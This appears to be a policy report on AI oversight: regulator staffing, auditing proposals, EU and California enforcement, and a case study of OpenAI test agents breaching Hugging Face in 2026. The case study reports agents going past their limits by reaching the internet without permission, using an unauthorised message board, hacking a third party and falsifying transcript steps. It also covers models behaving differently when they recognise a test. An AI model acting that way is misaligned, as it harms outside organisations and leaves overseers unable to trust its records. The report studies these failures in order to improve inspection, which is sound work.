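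OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Companies may prefer one competent federal tester to a series of state laws, so their support does not mean that the centre is too weak to trouble them. Direct funding from companies would be more worrying. The Institute for Progress supports a bill that would create a foundation to let industry and charities pay for some of the centre's activities. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when the firms they checked stopped paying them directly, so such a foundation would need strict limits on who could fund model testing.

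### Three directors and a new chain of command

In April 2026, the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Fall left after about three months. The journalist Derek Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Arvind Raman would become acting director. Raman also runs the centre's much larger parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

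The lines of authority changed during the same months. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Under the plan reported in October, the three officials moving to the White House would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

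Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Testers who work beside the people deciding on a release can warn them quickly, but outsiders will find it harder to learn what those people were told. Even with a larger budget, the centre would still need to explain why it stopped publishing its reports, which members of Congress began asking about in August.

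### State enforcers

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 in court and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not set up a team to test models, so the Attorney General's lawyers have to rely mostly on incident reports, employees who come forward and companies' own documents.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, creates a specialised office in the Department of Financial Services. The department has long experience of supervising banks and insurers, which includes requesting and checking documents. It will still have to compete with AISI, CAISSI and the developers for people who understand frontier models.

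### Why skilled staff are hard to hire

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. The AI Office's salaries of up to $120,000 would be good in most European professions, and its staff pay little tax. But Transformer reports that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. CAISI is better placed than the AI Office but still far behind the companies. The Institute for Progress says CAISI would have to use special pay schemes to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal limit.

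Since no government can match these salaries, a public body has to offer other attractions, such as interesting work, early access to models or a sense of public duty. Job security and hiring speed therefore matter more, and the AI Office does poorly on both. Its new contracts initially last one year and can total no more than six, so an expert who joins in 2027 must normally leave by 2033, taking with them what they have learned about how developers respond to questions.

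Recruitment is also slow. Candidates for the 2027 posts had to apply by 8 September 2026 and register in a separate EU database. When a post becomes free, the Commission searches the applications and may then invite a candidate to a computer-based test and an interview. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours stricter regulation, told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford has since taken a similar role.

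The AI Office can hire only EU citizens who know two official EU languages, which rules out a large share of the people working at frontier developers, including many who already live in Europe. AISI says it can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are few European AI experts, and that many prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

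The Commission also wants its staff to be balanced among the 27 member states. This preference is at least partly formal, because the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a notice for a post in the AI Office, refers to a list of under-represented member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought the preference was political and unwritten.

Public bodies also lose staff to each other. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved in the opposite direction. Such moves are less harmful than losses to industry because the expertise stays in government and may help the two bodies work together, but they don't increase the total supply of expertise.

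### A comparison with nuclear power

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 working reactors at 54 sites. That is about 50 people per site, including at least two full-time inspectors at each plant. For each frontier developer, the AI Office has about seven enforcement staff, AISI has about ten technical staff, and CAISI has three or four staff in total.

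The ratio exaggerates the difference, because many of the NRC's staff review designs for new reactors or regulate radioactive materials in hospitals and industry. Nuclear inspectors also have to visit the plant, whereas a tester in London can examine a model in California. And once a team has written a test, it can run it on other models with little extra work.

Much of the cost of AI oversight does not depend on the number of firms. The Institute for Progress estimated that developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year and that running tests and following the field would cost $13.7 million. A regulator overseeing a single developer would still need most of the first sum. Dividing staff by firms makes such a regulator look generously staffed when it may have barely enough people to do the job.

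The number of models, dangers and safety claims to examine is a better guide to an AI regulator's workload than the number of companies. A nuclear inspector can spend years learning how one plant works, but an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, and each new version needs fresh tests.

### How many people would ten developers need?

Suppose ten developers each release four important models a year, and an overseer checks every model for the four systemic risks in the Commission's guidance: biological attacks, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation. The overseer would then make 160 checks a year. The numbers of developers and models, and the times below, are invented.

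If each of the year's 160 checks takes two people two weeks, the total is 640 person-weeks, or 15 people working 44 weeks a year. If each check takes three people eight weeks, the total is 3,840 person-weeks, which requires about 87 people. The AI Office's safety unit has 38 people, enough to complete all of the shorter checks but fewer than half of the longer ones, even if nobody did anything else.

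A small body can therefore oversee ten companies if it accepts shallow checks or examines only the most dangerous models in depth. The second is usually better if the overseer can tell in advance which models are most dangerous. Automation also saves staff time, since software can send a model thousands of prompts, but people still have to read the results. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's working to find out whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was faulty.

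How much testers find also depends on their access to the model. If they can switch off its safeguards, they don't have to spend weeks getting around them, and if they see it a month before release, they have time for longer checks. Ten skilled people with early and deep access may find more than 50 who have only the public version. This fits the evidence from Gujarat, where doubling inspections had little effect.

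A regulator still needs a minimum number of staff. A team of ten with nobody who understands biology cannot properly judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, however good its programmers are. Each major danger needs at least two or three specialists, because one person can fall ill or resign. A body with legal powers also needs engineers to run the tests, lawyers to deal with the companies, and managers, so it probably needs several dozen people before it examines its first model. The AI Office is only slightly above that minimum, and a few departures from one specialist team could leave it unable to test for one of the dangers it is supposed to police.

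## Can an outside inspector find out what a frontier developer has done?

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside researchers and the State of California have published accounts of the breach, so it is a good test of what an inspector could have found out, and when.

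### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally.

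A fuller account followed in August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a June alert that did not stop the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a worried customer.

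| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident; it later repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
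| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had told it about the attack. This seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that its security team found the activity. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI knew about the attack by 17 July because the victim had announced it, but an internal alert two days later may have shown the company that its own agents were to blame. Outsiders can't tell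 from the published accounts whether OpenAI's staff would have made the connection without the announcement. An inspector could probably settle the question with the alert logs, the staff's messages from those days and some interviews.

The known extent of the problem also grew. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. By 30 September, it had sent notices about misaligned activity to 100 outside organisations, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it was working on a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face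 hack* (2026). OpenAI may have honestly reported what it knew at each stage, but an inspector who closed the case in July would have missed most of this.

### What each level of access can confirm

An inspector's access limits which of a developer's claims they can check.

| Access | What an inspector can confirm | What an inspector cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That the released model refuses a particular request, or that the company has published a safety framework | What unreleased models can do, or whether the company follows its framework |
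| Deeper model access, such as early versions and versions without safeguards | That a model has a dangerous ability, or that someone can get around a safeguard | That the model lacks an ability, or that the company contains it properly |
| Internal documents and staff | Who received a warning, what they decided and whether this followed company policy | That the records are complete and staff have left nothing important out |
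| Presence inside the company | Whether daily practice matches the written policy, and how staff handle warnings as they arise | What happens in teams or systems the inspector does not see |

An outside inspector would have found the public interface almost useless for discovering the Hugging Face breach. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agents ran with fewer safeguards than the public version of ChatGPT would have.

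Deeper access to the model would have helped an inspector establish that it was a skilled hacker. A single successful test proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts. The inspector also has to know that the model being tested is the one the company uses. A developer can provide a digital fingerprint of the model file, but the inspector needs access to the running system to check the fingerprint against it.

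Internal records would have shown much more, including that staff had considered stopping the evaluation on 27 June and decided against it. Interviews might also have revealed that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not understand the importance of what another team had seen in May. OpenAI says that when it resumed testing, it did not yet understand the wider implications of the agents' messages and internet access.

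An inspector working inside the company could have asked about the June alert more than a week before the attack began. They might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's own staff, who had more information and still decided to continue. An inspector would have helped most if they were free to talk to both teams and had the authority to delay the next test.

### An inspection, step by step

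METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, came closest to doing such an inspection. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods in enough detail to show where an outside inspector is likely to have difficulty.

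The first step is choosing what to check. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive the security damage was or how well the company responded. The investigators therefore could not check OpenAI's claim about how it discovered the breach. A regulator would probably have started with the omitted topics.

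The next step is getting access. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much larger set. They eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to know what to ask for. OpenAI seems to have shared additional material generously, but a less cooperative company could have refused to provide more after the first visit.

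An inspector also needs to run tests. OpenAI had shut down the main model for safety reasons and did not let the investigators use it, so they could not try to reproduce its behaviour. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Cutting off access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it leaves outsiders dependent on records of what the model did. A regulator could require the company to keep a secure copy for supervised tests.

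Those records need checking too. The investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check because a developer that left out many transcripts would also have to remove the matching messages. However, both sets of data came from OpenAI, and the agents themselves had tried to tamper with the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified steps. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

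The three investigators found it difficult to form a judgement because they had far more material than they could read. They searched it with AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied. An inspectorate would do better to use a model from a different developer, or at least to have two unrelated models analyse the same transcripts.

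The investigation still found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public interface or from the company's word alone.

METR's assignment did not include the last step, following up. It excluded OpenAI's planned repairs, and METR had no power to demand changes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR could say whether it considered a removal important. An inspector with a continuing role would return after a few months and simulate a similar incident to see whether the new monitoring caught it.

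### Would testing before release have caught it?

Testing before release would probably not have caught the breach, because the main model was never going to be released. It could still have helped indirectly, since outside testers can warn developers that a family of models has dangerous abilities or tends to exceed its instructions. OpenAI cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long hacking operations, and AISI's cyber exercises that July also produced unsanctioned actions.

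Such a warning does not show whether the developer can contain the next model during training and testing. To check this, an inspector must examine the test environment, the monitoring and the rules for stopping an experiment before the experiment starts. A rule that applies only on the day of release comes too late to prevent harm that a model can cause inside the company or from its network before then.

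Internal inspection would also be slower and more intrusive than testing a finished product. Developers run too many experiments, most of them harmless, for an inspector to approve each one. A more practical rule would require review when a developer reduces a highly capable model's safeguards and gives it hacking tools. That rule would have covered the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach.

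### When models behave differently under test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. An evaluator whose tests are easy to recognise will report a rate close to 1%, and running more tests will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

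In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. The Hugging Face agents' reaction to their test was more damaging. They could already get the answers they needed, but believed that an automated grader would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, but OpenAI says this belief caused many agents to continue the attack for days.

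A bad test result is still strong evidence, because the model has done what the evaluator was worried about, but a good result is weaker evidence. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, study records of real use and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. That reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI safety employees, mention that people are less able to monitor the reasoning of the company's newer Astra-class models.

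### Two proposals for outside review

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. An audit limited to products on sale would have missed the model that led the Hugging Face attack.

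The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, with considerable reliance on information from the company | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
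| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a fuller examination of the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, no auditor can currently promise to detect determined, well-organised deception by a frontier developer. This limit is important but less damaging than it sounds. In the case of OpenAI's June alert, staff misjudged a warning, and an auditor does not need AAL-4 to find a decision the company has recorded in its own files.

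Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or a serious incident. This would suit AI better than a yearly certificate, because only two weeks passed between the June alert and the height of the attack. The weakness is that developers would have to let the auditors in. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will give them reasons to. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal, although this does not make their technical arguments wrong.

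*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower kind of inspection. An outside reviewer would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. When the paper appeared, 12 companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews.

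A compliance review could draw on organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews, and technical material such as code and monitoring systems. In the least demanding version, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, the company announces that a review took place, and no release has to wait for the result. In the most demanding version, specialists also take part, the review uses all the other kinds of evidence, and the company must delay some actions until it complies in key areas.

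The modest version could do more harm than good. An organisation chart shows who should respond to an alert, but not whether anyone did. A public announcement might still reassure customers. This version would resemble Responsible Care's later certificates, which confirmed that a chemical company had a management system but did not measure its pollution. The demanding version could have tested one of California's main allegations, that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies, but a review every 12 months might have come too late to prevent the breach.

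Companies have legitimate security reasons to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer with a copy of a frontier model would be an attractive target for thieves. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading sensitive documents on site, taking nothing with them, and letting the company log which files they open. But the company should not be able to use these logs to identify employees who have raised concerns.

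### Who picks, pays and admits the auditor

OpenAI chose its outside investigators and decided how much access to give them. It did not pay METR, which refuses fees for this kind of assessment but accepted free computing credits. Without a fee, METR has one less reason to please a developer, but it still needs to be invited back. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that fear of discouraging future investigations affected some judgement calls while it was drafting and editing the report.

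A common fund could pay auditors without letting each company choose its own, as in the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors, along with disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. But because the field has so few experts, a body that imposes a waiting period on recent employees of AI companies may be left with people who do not know where to look.

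Under an American executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for judging which models need early government review and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, whose contracts restrict outside work and which do not depend on developers' money. This would protect the centres from developers, but less so from a government that funded them and wanted a particular answer.

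Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that three safety employees had left. OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators.

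The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues say that they acted within the working norms of the time and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

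The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and using outside evaluators does not entitle every employee to send them any information. But if staff do not know what they may discuss, they will probably say less than the rules allow. Homewood and colleagues had already listed self-censorship by employees as an obstacle to outside reviews. A written agreement could reduce it by naming the topics staff may discuss and giving them a confidential route to the inspector. A statute could go further and make it illegal to punish an employee for using that route.

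### Nuclear inspectors and Boeing's own engineers

American nuclear plants and aircraft makers both have overseers working inside them, but under very different arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors full time at each nuclear plant, employs them itself and can move them to another site. The operator must give them office space and prompt access to the plant, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The industry pays most of the NRC's costs through fees but cannot choose or dismiss the inspectors.

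Resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while the NRC had inspectors at the site. Inspectors who are there every day have more chances to notice a problem, but they still have to look in the right place and recognise it.

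The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. These employees acted on the regulator's behalf, but Boeing selected and paid them. The arrangement had an advantage, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA did and the agency had too few specialists to do all the work itself. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became very safe.

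The FAA's practice of having manufacturers' employees do some of its work failed badly with the 737 MAX. Boeing added flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees doing the FAA's work, in which 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals manufacturers choose for this work.

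Frontier developers have begun to admit outsiders for longer periods. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The assessors do not work for OpenAI, so they are more independent than Boeing's engineers were. But their position is less secure than that of nuclear inspectors, because OpenAI chose them and their access depends on its agreement.

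A regulator that wanted two of its own resident inspectors at each of ten developers would need 20 people, more than half the current staff of the AI Office's safety unit. The regulator could start with the few companies that have the most capable unreleased models. It could rotate inspectors between those companies so that the inspectors learn what normal practice looks like and do not become too attached to one developer.

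## What have binding AI laws made developers do so far?

By early December 2026, no authority in Europe or the United States had publicly fined a frontier developer under a law written for frontier AI. The EU's duties under such laws began only in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. The laws have led developers to produce safety documents and authorities to formally demand information. But the largest case so far, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, lists much older statutes on its cover page.

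| Law | What it requires | What the authority has done | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Assess and reduce systemic risks, keep documents, report serious incidents | Sent formal information requests; reportedly preparing two investigations | Most large developers signed the Code of Practice; OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions |
| **SB 53, California** | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | No publicly announced penalty | Published frameworks, many of which they already had |
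| **California's general business and nuisance laws** | Avoid unfair or misleading practices and dangers to the public | Subpoenaed and sued OpenAI | OpenAI announced new safeguards before the suit |
| **China's generative AI rules** | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many public services | Tests services before their launch | Delayed launches and filtered answers |

### The EU's powers, step by step

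Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

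The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. Its powers run from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
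| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To reduce a risk, only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission will usually start by requesting documents, because it can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the documents prove insufficient. It can go straight to an evaluation if it suspects a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can also hold talks with the provider before using its stronger powers. This sequence resembles the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

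Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure, or giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, as well as for failing to reduce risk. Fines for bad answers are useful to a small office because proving that an answer was false often takes less expertise than proving that a model is dangerous.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is a weaker deterrent for new companies with little revenue. A developer that has raised billions from investors but has turnover below €500 million risks at most €15 million.

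### How the Code of Practice fits in

The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail about how. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework for judging risks and to send the AI Office a report on each model before its release. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

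Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. The Code therefore makes the law more precise, and officials can check whether a report arrived much more easily than whether a company has reduced a risk enough.

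Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers meet the Code's reporting deadlines. Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that he learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog. But OpenAI could have reported it to the AI Office under the Code without his knowing, because the report would have been confidential.

### The year without enforcement powers

The Commission could not enforce the duties in their first year, and it had promised to be patient with signatories that acted in good faith but had not yet met all their commitments. Developers had until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

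OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in this period, when nobody could fine them. Several of them already had safety frameworks, so the frameworks are weak evidence that the law worked. The reports to the AI Office are better evidence, because companies had not generally sent a European regulator a report on each new model. But the reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether preparing them led a company to delay a release or add a safeguard.

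The Act had less effect when a developer was reluctant to give the Office what it wanted. The Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, and The Next Web reports that the Commission responded by promising a blueprint for "structured access" to such models.

The statute set the date on which fines would become possible, so a company that ignored its duties in 2025 could expect questions in 2026. This year therefore doesn't show how companies treat a law that nobody enforces. Large platforms likewise offered Europeans new feed options before the Commission opened any case under the Digital Services Act. Under both laws, companies took the public and fairly cheap steps early.

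### The first four months of enforcement

In July 2026, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts urged the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arose. Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that the Office had sent its first formal requests in late August to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

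The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic allow a more direct comparison between asking for information and demanding it. Agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

Before August, the Office could only have asked again. Its new powers allowed it to fine a company for an incomplete answer. It also had staff who could recognise that the voluntary documents left something out, and a legal power alone would not have provided that expertise.

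It is still unclear whether the formal requests produced better information. The Commission sent the requests about the breaches in October to find out whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information", so earlier reports that it was already "investigating" the companies referred to a less formal process. It had not publicly fined a developer or ordered one to change a model.

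Four months is a short time for EU enforcement. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act came more than two years after that law's duties began. However, a frontier model can become obsolete much sooner than that, so early information requests may matter more than eventual fines.

### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail because of an exemption in the AI Act, regardless of enforcement staffing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so lawyers questioned in October whether the Act covered the incidents.

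The European Commission can reasonably argue that the EU AI Act covers some risks before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

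OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents in the attack, was already public, so the exemption is hard to apply to it. But a decision limited to Sol would leave the more dangerous unreleased prototype outside the law.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot punish the July breach, because the duties applied then but the power to fine did not take effect until 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if a failure continued after that date or if a company gave misleading answers in the autumn.

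If the companies win the argument about the exemption, the AI Office could not police internal tests even if it hired more inspectors. If the Commission wins, the Office will need people who can judge whether a test environment was secure, which is much harder than checking that a report arrived on time.

### What SB 53 requires in California

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards but holds them to what they publish. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules.

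SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

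California's law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to a State Assembly analysis, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards, according to the same analysis, and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A developer with a poor framework can therefore comply by publishing it and following it.

Some duties cover models that the public never sees. Developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to the office's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned that agents might escape from a test.

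California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, as much as California's maximum for 1,500 violations.

### Frameworks and missing information

Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic and several other large developers had already published safety policies, so for them the law mainly made an existing practice harder to abandon and attached a penalty to breaking it.

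Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels. The law gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking a strict promise but not for making a loose one. No evidence shows that the law caused these changes, and competition between developers explains them just as well.

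Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are complying with the rest of the law. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance with New York City's law on hiring software was similarly hard to judge from outside.

Some of the missing information should become available from 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives. The California Legislature barred the office from including details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but even a total would show whether developers report anything.

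### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities "high". The Midas Project argued that this rating meant OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against the model deceiving or working against its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

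Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that had strong hacking abilities and could also work independently for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could work that way.

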